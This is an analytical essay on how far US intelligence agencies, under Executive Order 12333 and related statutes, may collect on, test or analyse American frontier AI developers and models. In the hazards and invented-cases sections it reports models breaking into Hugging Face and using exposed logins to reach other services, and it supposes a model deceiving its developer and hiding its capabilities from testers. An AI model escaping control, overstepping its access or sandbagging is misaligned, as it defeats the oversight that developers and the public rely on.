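# The foreign mandate of US intelligence agencies and the assessment of American AI systems

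## The intelligence community, its legal limits and what it means to assess an AI system

The US intelligence community consists of the federal agencies and offices that gather and analyze information for the President, military commanders and other officials. Its basic rules come from *Executive Order 12333*, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981 and George W. Bush last substantially amended in 2008. The order lists the members, assigns each its tasks, and limits what they may do with information about Americans, a category that includes most American companies. Most of the tasks concern foreign governments, organizations and persons.

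The most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, come mainly from the United States. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a clear lead, and Mahmood, a witness before the House committee on competition with China, put Chinese frontier AI about seven months behind. Because US intelligence agencies have a foreign mandate, they may fail to warn the government of dangers from American systems.

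### The argument for a blind spot

In its strongest form the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. An intelligence agency may collect and analyze information only for a task (a "mission") that law or presidential order has given it.
2. Those missions mostly concern foreign powers, foreign persons and international terrorists.
3. The leading developers are American companies, and agencies may collect, keep or share information about them only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved.
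4. New hazards appear first in the most capable models, months before a foreign rival has anything similar.
5. Therefore the most important hazards arise where the agencies have the least reason, and the least freedom, to look.

US intelligence agencies may do some work inside the country, despite the popular belief that they can't. The FBI coordinates counterintelligence (protection against foreign spying and sabotage) there. Other agencies may collect significant foreign intelligence there too, so long as they are not trying to learn about Americans' domestic activities. *What Happened at the Trump Administration's Annual Threat Assessment Hearing?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the agencies as "explicitly forbidden from operating inside U.S. borders", which is broader than the order's text. The argument here depends only on the weaker claim that analysts study foreign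 matters because their mission, budget and training direct them to.

In December 2026, the National Security Agency denied that it was slowing down American technology and described its work with AI labs as defense against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency explained even its direct work with American developers by reference to foreign threats, much as the second premise would lead one to expect. But that direct work is hard to reconcile with a simple picture of agencies that cannot see American developers.

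Any blind spot could also stem from a lack of staff and technical skill rather than from legal limits. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says the federal government "lacked the staff, mandate, and technical capacity" to foresee trends such as AI's rising demand for energy. This criticism covers the whole government, and of the three things it lists, only the mandate is a matter of law. If the main shortage is skilled people, rewriting an intelligence charter would do little to fix the problem.

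### Who belongs to the intelligence community

Six members matter most for AI. The table gives their tasks and main limits under the order.

| Member | Where it sits | Main tasks | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of National Intelligence (DNI) and the Director's office | Answers to the President | Heads the community, sets priorities, assigns analysis | The office collects only openly or from public sources |
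| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Independent agency | Foreign intelligence, counterintelligence, covert action | No internal security functions in the United States |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Defense Department | Signals intelligence (mainly intercepted communications); security of the government's most sensitive computer systems | Signals intelligence must serve foreign intelligence, counterintelligence or military support |
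| FBI intelligence elements | Justice Department | Foreign intelligence and counterintelligence | Attorney General's supervision and guidelines |
| Office of Intelligence and Analysis | Department of Homeland Security | Intelligence for national and departmental needs | Collects only openly or from public sources |
| Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence | Energy Department | Intelligence for national and departmental needs | Collects only openly or from public sources |

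The other members include the Defense Intelligence Agency, the two agencies for satellites and mapping, the intelligence arms of the military services, and offices in the State and Treasury departments. The order allows additions, which is how the Space Force's intelligence arm joined in 2021. It lists no Commerce Department office, so the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce office that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, is a civilian body.

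The FBI is unusual in the intelligence community because it is also a police force. The order does not change law-enforcement powers, so an FBI agent who investigates a crime at an AI company is not relying on an intelligence mission.

Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence (DNI) in the intelligence reform act of 2004, which, as Lawfare recounts, followed a scathing commission report on the agencies' conduct before the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Director can assign analytic work across the community, but most members still belong to departments whose secretaries keep their own legal responsibilities. In October 2026, the President also put the current Director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a federal AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force's members include the chairman of the Federal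 Trade Commission, a consumer-protection and competition regulator. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, described the group's focus as using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. The country's top intelligence official is therefore leading domestic policy work, but that does not by itself mean the agencies under him gained a new mission.

### Why the line between foreign and domestic exists

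Congress created the CIA in the National Security Act of 1947 and denied it police, subpoena and law-enforcement powers, along with any internal security functions. Many lawmakers feared a secret police and did not want one agency to handle both foreign espionage and domestic policing. The FBI remained responsible for domestic security work.

The CIA and NSA did not confine themselves to foreign intelligence. In 1975, after newspapers reported that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War, the Senate set up an investigating committee under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. The Church Committee's hearings and its 1976 final report documented abuses across several agencies. The CIA had opened Americans' mail for about twenty years and kept files on antiwar activists. The FBI had run a secret program, COINTELPRO, to disrupt domestic political groups, and had tried to discredit Martin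 Luther King Jr. The NSA and its predecessors had obtained copies of millions of international telegrams from three American cable companies.

The telegram program, code-named SHAMROCK, is probably the closest of these to AI assessment, because the companies handed over the telegrams voluntarily, though their consent did not protect the people who had written the messages. An AI developer that lends an agency a model is sharing its own product, which seems different unless it also shares users' conversations.

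Gerald Ford issued an executive order on intelligence in 1976, Jimmy Carter replaced it in 1978, and Reagan replaced Carter's in December 1981. Reagan wanted stronger collection as well as limits. The original text of his order, *United States Intelligence Activities* (1981), kept the ban on internal security functions for the CIA. It also put special emphasis on countering foreign intelligence services that target "United States corporations", so protecting American companies from foreign spies has been an intelligence concern since the order was issued. When Bush revised the order in 2008, most of the changes dealt with the new DNI's authority. ODNI's *Civil Liberties and Privacy Information Paper* (2008) notes that the revision did not change the permitted categories of information about Americans or the definition of a "US person", which the paper calls "expansive" and which includes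 American corporations.

Civil-liberties groups think the limits are still too weak. In a statement for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Guariglia (2026) argued that the government has spied on Americans unconstitutionally under mostly secret interpretations of the law, and that AI greatly increases what it can do with the data. Anyone who wants intelligence agencies to examine American developers more closely has to address that history as well as the legal texts.

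*The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) describes a legal system that regulates information at the points where an agency collects, retains or disseminates it, and that assumes the information comes in traceable units which someone can tag and delete. Feldman's concern is the agencies' own use of AI, for which that assumption no longer holds. But a system built this way also makes it hard to say whether an intelligence agency may assess a particular model, because running a test on a piece of software is not obviously the same kind of act as opening a file on a company.

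### Four activities that go by the name of assessment

*Collection* means gathering information about a developer's staff, security, unreleased models and plans. The rules on US persons restrict this activity most, though they treat public information, or information a company gives willingly, very differently from information an agency obtains secretly.

*Analysis* means writing a judgment from information that the government already holds or can read in public. The Annual Threat Assessment, the community's yearly report to Congress, is an example. Gabbard (2026) presented it in March as the community's view rather than her own, in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*. Analysis can also cover American products. The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?* recounts that in mid-2026 the Five Eyes alliance of the United States and four English-speaking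 partners warned publicly that frontier models would be capable of large-scale cyberattacks within months. Because American companies lead the field, this warning was largely about American models. *Memo to the President for Intelligence* (2025), from the technology-policy group SCSP, had gone further and proposed regular assessments comparing American and foreign capabilities.

*Testing* means running the model and measuring what it can do, for example at finding flaws in software. It requires access to the model, computing power and people who know how to run the tests, but it need not involve any information about individuals. Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reported in May that the NSA had been testing Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had held back from full release because of its hacking ability. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions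 the US Government Should Answer* describes an NSA-led group that was to develop a framework for giving the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. The article objects that the group need not disclose how it assesses the models. An agency can also test on another's behalf, since the order allows members to lend equipment, technical knowledge and experts to any department.

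*Procurement review* means checking a model or its supplier before the government buys. It can end in a severe finding that has little to do with what the model can do or how dangerous it is. In February 2026 the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* notes that the Pentagon had never before used that label on an American company. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the department applied it because Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model, Claude, for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

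People switch between these meanings, which confuses the debate. Defense One reported that in May 2026 officials were divided over whether the intelligence agencies or the Commerce Department should evaluate models, and that Commerce was resisting a White House plan for an evaluation center inside the intelligence community. Commerce had just signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The dispute was about testing, but someone who hears "spy agencies will assess American AI companies" is more likely to picture intelligence collection and object to that, even though testing need not involve it.

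### Four hazards

The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as the Center for American Progress summarizes it, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. That classification works well for engineers, but for intelligence law it is more useful to sort hazards by who, if anyone, is behind the harm. On that basis, four hazards need to be considered separately.

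A foreign service may steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or recruit an employee, and a foreign rival company may train its own model on the American model's answers. The argument for a blind spot is weakest here, because counterintelligence exists to counter spying by foreign powers. Critics instead say the agencies are making too little effort. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reported that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that agencies had not kept pace with Chinese theft and should commit more resources. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith says the agencies lag because much sensitive technology, once held in government laboratories and a bounded defense industry, is now in private companies.

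*Misuse by foreign actors.* A foreign government or terrorist group might use an American model to break into networks or help build a weapon. The agencies have an obvious interest because the user is foreign, but to judge the danger they must know what the American model can do.

Anyone else, including an American criminal, could run the same attack with the same model. Only the attacker's identity would differ, and investigators often do not know it when an attack begins, which makes this boundary much harder to apply than to define.

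In cases of *misalignment*, the model itself pursues aims or methods that its developer did not intend. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, roamed the internet for four days and used exposed logins to reach at least four other services. By that account, no foreign power was involved and no human chose the target. The argument that there is a blind spot is strongest in cases like this. The gap may also exist outside the United States and have causes other than law. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists about how to detect AI systems outside human control. It concludes that the work needs network monitoring, financial intelligence and the study of institutions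 together, and that no single institution combines them for this purpose.

### The questions to ask, in order

Whether a given body may assess a given model depends on the pairing of activity and hazard. An analyst who writes about Chinese theft from an American lab is on familiar ground. An agency that secretly gathered information about the same lab because its model might be misaligned would be in serious legal difficulty. For any particular case, a reader can work through these questions:

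1. Which hazard is at issue, and does anyone know or reasonably suspect that a foreign actor is involved?
2. Which activity does the body propose: collection, analysis, testing or procurement review?
3. Does the body have a mission that covers this hazard, or is it lending technical help to another body that does?
4. Will it handle information about the developer, its employees or its users, and if so, do the rules on US persons allow that?
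5. How will it get access to the model: through public release, by agreement, by purchase, or under a legal power to compel the developer?
6. Does it have the staff and computing power to do the work?
7. If it finds something alarming, can it restrict the model itself, or must it persuade someone else to act?

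## Whether a hazard from an American model falls within an intelligence mission

An intelligence agency needs a mission before it may collect or analyze information, so a danger from an American model has to fall within one. It easily does if a foreign government, group or person is behind the danger. If no foreigner is involved, most agencies probably have no mission of their own that covers it. The intelligence offices of the Homeland Security and Energy departments have a stronger claim to such a mission than the CIA, the NSA or the FBI's intelligence elements, but their claim is also limited.

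Courts have done little to settle this question. By its own terms, Executive Order 12333 concerns only the internal management of the executive branch and gives nobody a right to sue. In practice, government lawyers decide most of what the order means.

### What the law counts as intelligence

Section 1.1 of the order sets the goal of the whole intelligence effort, which is to give the President the information needed for foreign, defense and economic policy and for protecting national interests from "foreign security threats". The section also puts special emphasis on threats from terrorism and from weapons of mass destruction, and the word "foreign" appears in neither phrase. An American model that helped an American build a nerve agent would arguably fall under that emphasis, even though the phrase "foreign security threats" alone suggests that domestic threats are out of scope. However,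 Section 1.1 only states goals, and other sections assign the agencies' tasks.

Those tasks depend on three terms defined in section 3.5 of the order. Congress defined them in nearly the same words in section 3003 of title 50 of the U.S. Code (*Definitions*, 2023).

- *Foreign intelligence* is information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organizations or persons, or of international terrorists.
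- *Counterintelligence* is information and activities meant to protect against espionage, other intelligence activities, sabotage or assassination on behalf of foreign powers, organizations or persons, or of international terrorists.
- *National intelligence* is all intelligence, from any source and any place, that meets two conditions. It must pertain to more than one federal agency. It must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a threat to the country or its people, property or interests, or "any other matter bearing on United States national or homeland security".

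The definitions of foreign intelligence and counterintelligence both depend on who is acting. They cover foreign organizations and persons as well as governments, so a Chinese laboratory, a Russian criminal gang and a lone foreign programmer all qualify. A model is neither a person nor an organization, so one that misbehaves on its own in an American company's data center falls outside both definitions. The definition of national intelligence depends instead on subject matter, which is very broad and includes homeland security. A model that could disable hospitals bears on homeland security regardless of who built it.

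National intelligence is a kind of intelligence, so information must already count as intelligence before the two conditions can apply. Under both the order and the statute, intelligence "includes" foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. If those categories are only examples, a purely domestic hazard can be national intelligence, but if they are the whole of intelligence, it cannot, however grave it is.

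The word "includes" doesn't settle the question. The drafters used "means" when they defined foreign intelligence, which suggests that they chose "includes" because they wanted a looser term. But Congress also used "includes" to introduce the list of intelligence community members. That list has its own catch-all clause for later additions, and *Homeland Security* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, treats the community as having exactly 18 members.

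### The missions, agency by agency

Section 1.7 of the order assigns each agency its work, and the differences in wording bear on whether a hazard from an American model falls within an agency's mission. The CIA and the FBI's intelligence elements are to collect, analyze and distribute "foreign intelligence and counterintelligence". The Defense Intelligence Agency has the same task, plus intelligence related to defense. The NSA handles signals intelligence and the mapping agency handles imagery and maps, both for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence purposes. The intelligence arms of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps deal with defense matters and counterintelligence. The National Reconnaissance Office develops and operates satellites.

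The order words the mandate differently for the offices at State, Treasury, Homeland Security, Energy and the Drug Enforcement Administration. They collect and analyze "information, intelligence, and counterintelligence" in support of "national and departmental missions". The order uses almost the same wording for the DNI's office. None of these offices may collect secretly.

The difference looks deliberate, because drafters who wrote "foreign intelligence" for the CIA left out "foreign" for the departmental offices and added the plainer word "information". These offices have the widest missions, though their means of collection are the weakest. One explanation for the wording is that an office that reads public sources and asks questions openly poses less danger to Americans, so it can cover a wider subject. Another is that a department such as Treasury needs its intelligence office to support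 its ordinary work, much of which is domestic.

The list in section 1.7 adds to duties that come from statutes or other parts of the order, so a reader who finds no mission in the list still has to check those sources.

### The CIA's bar on internal security functions

Congress imposed an extra limit on the CIA in the National Security Act of 1947, so no executive order can remove it. The limit is still in force in section 3036 of title 50 of the U.S. Code (2020).

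Congress never defined "internal security functions". After the press exposed the CIA's domestic spying, Gerald Ford set up a commission in 1975 under his vice president, Nelson Rockefeller, which tried to work out what the phrase meant. The Rockefeller Commission's *Legal Analysis* separates the question of whether the agency has authority to do something from the question of whether some rule forbids it. The agency needs authority because it has only the powers that the Constitution and statutes give it.

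The commission conceded that the 1947 Act does not expressly confine the CIA to foreign intelligence, but it found that limit in the legislative history and in consistent practice. It concluded that the subject of the information matters more than where the agency finds it, so the CIA may gather foreign intelligence from willing sources in the United States. But the CIA may not gather information about an American's domestic activities unless there is reason to suspect espionage or similar illegal work for a foreign power. The commission admitted that foreign intelligence was a term "with no settled meaning", and that its scope was unclear for information with both foreign and domestic aspects. Much of the information about an AI model used around the world has both.

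The commission proposed judging whether an activity violates the bar by its principal purpose. Under this test, an activity is unlawful if its principal purpose is to prosecute crimes or protect against civil disorder or insurrection, but lawful, within limits, if that purpose is foreign intelligence or the CIA's own security. The CIA does not break the rule merely by holding a file with an American's name in it, since the test considers why the agency built the file and how it used it.

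The bar on internal security functions may not prevent the CIA from studying a misaligned American model to protect the American public. The commission had crime, riots and insurrection in mind, and faulty software is none of these. The CIA would still need authority for the study, which requires some link to foreign intelligence, and there is none on these facts.

The 1947 Act also had a proviso, reprinted by the Rockefeller Commission, that let other departments keep producing "departmental intelligence". The idea that a department may have intelligence needs separate from the CIA's therefore dates from the agency's founding.

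### The narrow reading

On the narrow reading, a purely domestic hazard is a matter for the police, regulators or civilian scientists, not for intelligence agencies. Supporters can cite the goal of protection from "foreign security threats" and section 2.2 of the order, which states its purpose as better foreign intelligence and the detection of international terrorism, weapons proliferation and foreign espionage. They can also argue that the phrase "gathered within or outside the United States", in the definition of national intelligence, describes where information is collected and not what it is about. If the Rockefeller Commission was right to separate place from subject, permission to gather information in California does not make Californian matters a subject for intelligence.

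Recent presidential direction also fits this reading. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by Donald Trump in June, directs the DNI to prioritize collecting and analyzing "foreign AI technologies" and foreign AI policies that threaten the United States. It treats American developers mainly as suppliers and partners. The DNI, the NSA and the Defense and Energy departments are to help willing companies secure their models, such as by sharing threat intelligence and helping to vet staff. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" to cover unintentional faults and technical malfunctions, but no provision of the public text uses the term, though a classified annex may.

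The narrow reading is hard to reconcile with the Homeland Security office's work. GAO opened its 2023 review with the unrest in Portland, Oregon, in 2020 and the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, as examples of why timely threat information matters. It criticized the office because it had identified specific threats before January 6 but published nothing about them until afterwards. That criticism makes sense only if domestic threats are part of the office's job. The Brennan Center, which wants tighter limits on the office, also lists domestic terrorism among its missions.

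### The broad reading

Supporters of the broad reading argue that Congress no longer wanted a foreign-only system after the attacks of September 11, and they cite the changes it made in 2004. Before then, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, national intelligence meant intelligence that concerned more than one department, and it excluded the FBI's counterintelligence and law-enforcement activities except under agreed procedures. Congress removed that exclusion and added the language about threats and homeland security. It also struck the word "Foreign" from the name of the National Foreign Intelligence Program, the main intelligence budget.

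The CIA's statute requires the agency's director to evaluate "intelligence related to the national security". Congress defined an almost identical phrase as another name for national intelligence. Read literally, these provisions give the CIA a duty to evaluate intelligence on any matter bearing on homeland security. This is probably the best textual argument that the definition of national intelligence does more than sort information into categories.

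The broad reading also relies on the intelligence offices inside departments. Homeland Security's mission includes harm inside the country, and the Energy Department maintains the nuclear stockpile and works on the security of the electric grid. If a model poses a threat that falls within either mission, an office assigned to support "departmental missions" can study it, whether or not a foreigner is involved.

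Finally, section 1.4(i) of the order directs the intelligence community to perform other functions "related to intelligence activities" that the President may assign. On the broad reading, the President could direct the agencies to watch for misaligned American models.

### Whether the broad definition creates a mission

The evidence favors the view that the definition of national intelligence only determines who directs and shares intelligence that some agency already has the power to gather, and does not itself create a mission. However, a common version of this view is overstated.

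That version treats the definition only as a rule about sharing. Section 1.3(a)(1) supports it by letting the DNI decide whether intelligence pertains to more than one agency "for the purpose of access to and sharing of information". The ODNI paper on the 2008 revision also discusses the definition alongside the guidelines for providing, using and sharing information. But the same term appears in section 1.3(b)(17), under which the DNI directs the tasking, collection and analysis of national intelligence, so the definition affects what agencies collect as well as what they share.

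Even so, directing agencies is different from enlarging what they may do. The DNI must use the tasking power consistently with applicable law and with full consideration of the rights of US persons, and the order separately subjects information about them to procedures that the Attorney General approves. The definition's structure also suggests a limit, because the phrase about "any other matter" is part of a condition that intelligence must meet, and such a condition narrows a category.

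It's hard to believe that Congress or George W. Bush meant the definition to create missions for every agency. If it did, the CIA would have a mission to study ordinary violent crime, because such crime threatens people in the United States and concerns several federal agencies. The careful differences of wording in section 1.7 would then have almost no effect, and the CIA would come very close to the internal security work that Congress forbade.

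The argument from departmental missions is stronger because section 1.7 does assign those missions, but it is uncertain how far they extend. The Department of Homeland Security's *Office of Intelligence and Analysis Intelligence Oversight Program and Guidelines* (2017) lists the office's national and departmental missions under separate headings, which at least confirms that the department distinguishes them. Under the U.S. Code (2015), some of the office's statutory duties involve helping to prevent and respond to terrorist attacks. Those duties would not cover a model merely because it deceives its developer, so the office would need to show that the model threatens homeland security in some other way, such as by endangering infrastructure.

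The office's record also explains why people worry about reading its mission broadly. An office that does so without checking itself can do a lot of damage, even with only public sources. In July 2020 the office distributed intelligence products about American journalists, and the department's lawyers later found that these broke its privacy and civil-liberties policies. GAO found that the office had not done the audits of its information systems and bulk data that its own guidelines required.

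Section 1.4(i) gives the President considerable room to assign new functions. A new function must be consistent with federal law and the rest of the order, and it must be related to "intelligence activities", which the order defines as whatever it already authorizes the agencies to do. This definition is partly circular, but "related to" requires only a loose connection. Testing American models for hacking ability is easily related to studying what foreign hackers could do with them. Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, 2026) gives the NSA a part in classified benchmarking of AI models' cyber capabilities, and that assignment is easier to justify than one to monitor American models for deception. A President could also amend Executive Order 12333 itself, but an amendment could not remove the CIA's statutory bar.

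The task force under Jay Clayton is a poor example of this power because its reported duties are not intelligence collection or analysis. According to the Associated Press, the group is to coordinate the federal AI effort and reach out to companies, consumers and others, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

An intelligence agency can help a civilian body with work that falls outside the agency's own mission. The 2008 revision of section 2.6 added "other civil authorities" to the bodies that intelligence agencies may assist. ODNI explained that the change reflected existing practices, such as sharing imagery to help fight California wildfires and respond to Hurricane Katrina, though neither was a foreign intelligence matter. The same provision would let the NSA lend specialists to a civilian office studying a misaligned model, provided that the NSA's general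 counsel approved each loan.

The DNI may also send "advisory tasking" to departments outside the intelligence community, asking for information relevant to national security. Under the order, they must respond as fully as they can. Department heads must also give the DNI access to such information unless the law or the President excludes it. The DNI could therefore ask the Commerce Department what its testers know about an American model, but receiving the answer would not give the CIA a mission to investigate the company.

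### What the readings imply for five agencies

The table shows what each body could do on its own about a hazard with no foreign actor or international terrorist behind it.

| Body | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Nothing, except to protect its own staff and systems | Evaluate relevant intelligence from others, without internal security functions |
| NSA | No signals intelligence; its separate work securing sensitive government systems continues | Related functions that the President assigns, such as benchmarking |
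| FBI | Criminal investigation, outside its intelligence mission | The same, with wider sharing of the results as national intelligence |
| Homeland Security intelligence office | Little beyond terrorism | Analysis of threats to homeland security, from open or public sources |
| Energy intelligence office | Little, apart from technical support to other agencies | Analysis of threats to the department's own work, including the grid and nuclear security |

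The choice of reading matters most for the intelligence offices at Homeland Security and Energy, and least for the FBI, which can investigate a crime in any case. Neither office would be a natural place for the task. Both depend on what a developer publishes or chooses to tell them, and a Department of Homeland Security policy instruction confirms that its office may not conduct signals intelligence. Energy at least has scientists to draw on, since section 1.12 of the order requires the department to provide expert technical and research help to the rest of the intelligence community.

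### Four invented cases

If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of an American model, the theft is espionage for a foreign power and therefore a counterintelligence matter on either reading. The FBI would lead inside the United States, while the CIA could pursue the service abroad and the NSA could look for signs of the theft in foreign communications. The agencies could also assess the model itself, because a foreign government that holds the weights has the model's capabilities, and information about a foreign government's capabilities is foreign intelligence by definition.

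If a foreign group uses an American model to attack a power grid, information about the group's activities is foreign intelligence, and protecting against its sabotage is counterintelligence. An agency is probably also allowed to study the model before any particular group has done anything, because what foreign groups can do depends partly on the tools they can get. This argument extends to nearly every model that an American company sells to the public, since foreigners can usually get access to those too. The narrow reading therefore permits more work on hacking and weapons than it first appears to. It permits less work on a model that the developer has not released, unless the agency has reason to expect a release or a theft.

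If an American criminal carries out the same attack with the same model, information about it is neither foreign intelligence nor counterintelligence, because the definition of counterintelligence covers sabotage only on behalf of foreigners or international terrorists. The FBI would investigate under its law-enforcement powers. Homeland Security's intelligence office could warn other utilities, and the Energy Department's could study the effect on the grid, if their departmental missions reach that far. The CIA would have to stay out once it was clear that the attacker had no foreign link. Until then, agencies could reasonably look for one, and anything they had already learned about the model's hacking ability would be just as useful to the FBI.

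In the last case, a model deceives its own developer during training, with no foreigner involved and no crime committed. On the narrow reading, no intelligence agency has a mission to investigate. On the broad reading, the deception might bear on national security if the model were capable enough, but an agency would still need a task that covered it. Homeland Security or Energy could have one if, for example, grid operators relied on the model. The CIA and NSA could examine a model they used themselves, since protecting their own systems is part of their work. The June White House memorandum also requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be reliable and controllable.

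An agency might also discover the deception by accident. If NSA staff were testing the same model for hacking ability and noticed that it was hiding what it could do, their finding would be outside the purpose of the test. The Rockefeller Commission thought the CIA could pass on domestic information it had acquired incidentally during authorized foreign intelligence work. Similar reasoning would let the NSA alert a civilian agency, but it would not give the NSA a mission to look for more.

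## What intelligence agencies may collect about an American AI developer

An American AI developer is normally a US person, so an intelligence agency with a mission to study its model must still follow the rules on US persons. Under those rules, the agency may read whatever the developer publishes and test a model that the developer hands over. Investigating the developer secretly is much harder, and the most intrusive methods require probable cause to believe the developer is linked to a foreign power.

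The rules therefore support the blind-spot argument less than its third premise suggests. But if a hazard has no foreign link, the rules leave the agency dependent on what the developer chooses to show it.

### Why a company counts as a US person

Section 3.5(k) of Executive Order 12333 lists four kinds of US person: citizens, known permanent residents, unincorporated associations substantially composed of either, and corporations incorporated in the United States. A company's status therefore depends on where it incorporated, not on the nationality of its owners and staff or the location of its data centers.

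The one exception is a corporation "directed and controlled by a foreign government or governments". A minority stake held by a Gulf state's investment fund would not normally be enough. Private foreign ownership isn't enough either, so a private Chinese AI company's Delaware subsidiary would be a US person unless the Chinese government directed and controlled it. The order doesn't define how much influence amounts to control, which leaves room for argument about companies from countries where the state has a lot of influence over private business.

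Under *Central Intelligence Agency Intelligence Activities*, the guidelines that the CIA and the Attorney General approved in 2017, a subsidiary incorporated abroad, such as an American developer's British subsidiary, is not a US person, even if an American company owns all of it. An association can be a US person without an American majority, provided that the American share is more than insignificant, so a loose international group that maintains an open-source model might qualify. The CIA presumes that anyone inside the United States is a US person and that anyone outside it is not, until it has specific information to the contrary.

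A model is not a US person, but facts about a model are often facts about the company that made it. The CIA may keep a company's name as the maker of a product, as in "Boeing 737", so an analyst could record that OpenAI makes ChatGPT without further justification. The CIA would need another ground for keeping a finding that a model had deceived its developer's safety team, because that goes beyond naming a product. The agency may also keep information after replacing a name with a generic term such as "investor", but so few companies lead frontier AI that "a US developer" would do little to hide which one is meant.

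### What section 2.3 permits

Section 2.3 allows agencies to collect, retain or disseminate information about US persons only under procedures that the head of the agency or its department has established and the Attorney General has approved. The procedures must allow this for ten types of information. The examples in the table do not come from the order.

| Permitted type | How it might arise with an AI developer |
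|---|---|
| Publicly available, or collected with the consent of the person concerned | A published safety report, or a model lent for testing |
| Foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, including about companies | A foreign service's plan to steal a model |
| Obtained in a lawful foreign intelligence, counterintelligence, international drug or international terrorism investigation | Company records found while investigating a suspected spy on the staff |
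| Needed to protect the safety of people or organizations | Signs that someone is using a model to plan an attack |
| Needed to protect intelligence sources, methods and activities | A leak from a developer that does secret work for an agency |
| About potential sources or contacts, to judge their suitability | The background of an engineer whom an agency hopes to approach |
| Arising from a lawful personnel, physical or communications security investigation | Checks on an engineer who needs a security clearance |
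| From overhead reconnaissance not directed at specific US persons | A satellite image that happens to show a data center |
| Incidentally obtained signs of a possible crime | Evidence of illegal hacking found during other work |
| Necessary for administrative purposes | Details needed to sign a contract with the developer |

The category for safety looks the most useful for a dangerous model with no foreign link, because it covers "any persons or organizations" regardless of who is causing the danger. But the procedures must also be consistent with the authorities in Part 1 of the order, which sets out the agencies' missions. The CIA's guidelines apply this by requiring both that the collection relate to one of the agency's responsibilities and that the information fall within a permitted type, so fitting the safety category is not enough on its own.

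Under its earlier rules, the CIA could keep even public information about a US person only if it related to a mission responsibility, according to the agency's *Talking Points on AR 2-2 for HPSCI SSCI Meeting* (2013), prepared for a meeting with the congressional intelligence committees. The 2017 guidelines keep that principle by requiring every CIA activity to relate to the agency's responsibilities.

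These rules can also apply to civilian bodies. ODNI notes that the 2008 revision requires any part of a department to comply with Part 2 of the order when it performs foreign intelligence or counterintelligence functions, even if it is outside the intelligence community. CAISI's ordinary testing of American models is probably not such a function, but Part 2 would probably apply if CAISI started gathering information on foreign developers for intelligence purposes.

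### The ban on collecting information about domestic activities

People who object to intelligence work on American companies most often cite a proviso in section 2.3(b). Inside the United States, the FBI collects foreign intelligence that is "not otherwise obtainable". Other authorized agencies may also collect it when the intelligence is significant, but none of their foreign intelligence collection may be for the purpose of acquiring information about "the domestic activities of United States persons".

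This is narrower than a general ban on studying Americans at home:

- It restricts "such elements", which most naturally means the other authorized agencies just mentioned. It therefore binds the CIA and the NSA but not the FBI.
- It restricts the collection of foreign intelligence. It doesn't mention counterintelligence, so it does not stop an inquiry into foreign spying on an American lab.
- It qualifies a sentence about collection within the United States.
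- It depends on purpose. An agency that learns something about a developer while pursuing a genuine foreign target has not broken it.

The CIA's guidelines and ODNI's *Intelligence Activities Procedures Approved by the Attorney General* (2020) repeat the proviso without the words "by such elements". This omission makes it easier to argue that the ban also covers foreign intelligence that the CIA and ODNI collect abroad, although the sentence still begins with collection inside the United States.

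The proviso is needed because foreign intelligence, though by definition about foreigners or international terrorists, can also reveal what US persons are doing domestically. For example, a Canadian engineer on a temporary work visa is a foreign person, so information about that engineer's activities is foreign intelligence. Without the proviso, the CIA could ask people about the engineer to learn about the employer's next training run. The proviso forbids this because the real purpose is to learn about the training run, which is a domestic activity of a US person.

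The order doesn't define "domestic activities". Training a model in Texas for American customers surely qualifies, but selling the same model to a foreign ministry is harder to classify.

The proviso probably doesn't affect published material, because it is part of the provision on foreign intelligence that an agency can't otherwise obtain. The provision on public information and information collected with consent has no equivalent limit. An agency lawyer might still ask why analysts want a developer's safety report, but the answer would depend on the agency's mission rather than on the proviso.

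### Searches, surveillance and undercover work

Section 2.4 requires agencies to use the "least intrusive collection techniques feasible" inside the United States or against US persons abroad. An agency that can get what it needs by reading a document or asking the company should do that before it looks for an informant. The CIA allows a more intrusive technique only where a less intrusive one cannot produce intelligence of the required "nature, reliability, and timeliness". A developer may have reasons to present its own model favorably, so an agency with a valid mission could argue that the company's account was not reliable enough.

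Most intelligence agencies may not use certain techniques, regardless of need. The CIA may not conduct electronic surveillance inside the United States, except for training, testing equipment or countering hostile surveillance. With narrow exceptions, the FBI is the only intelligence agency that may search property there without consent or physically follow a US person.

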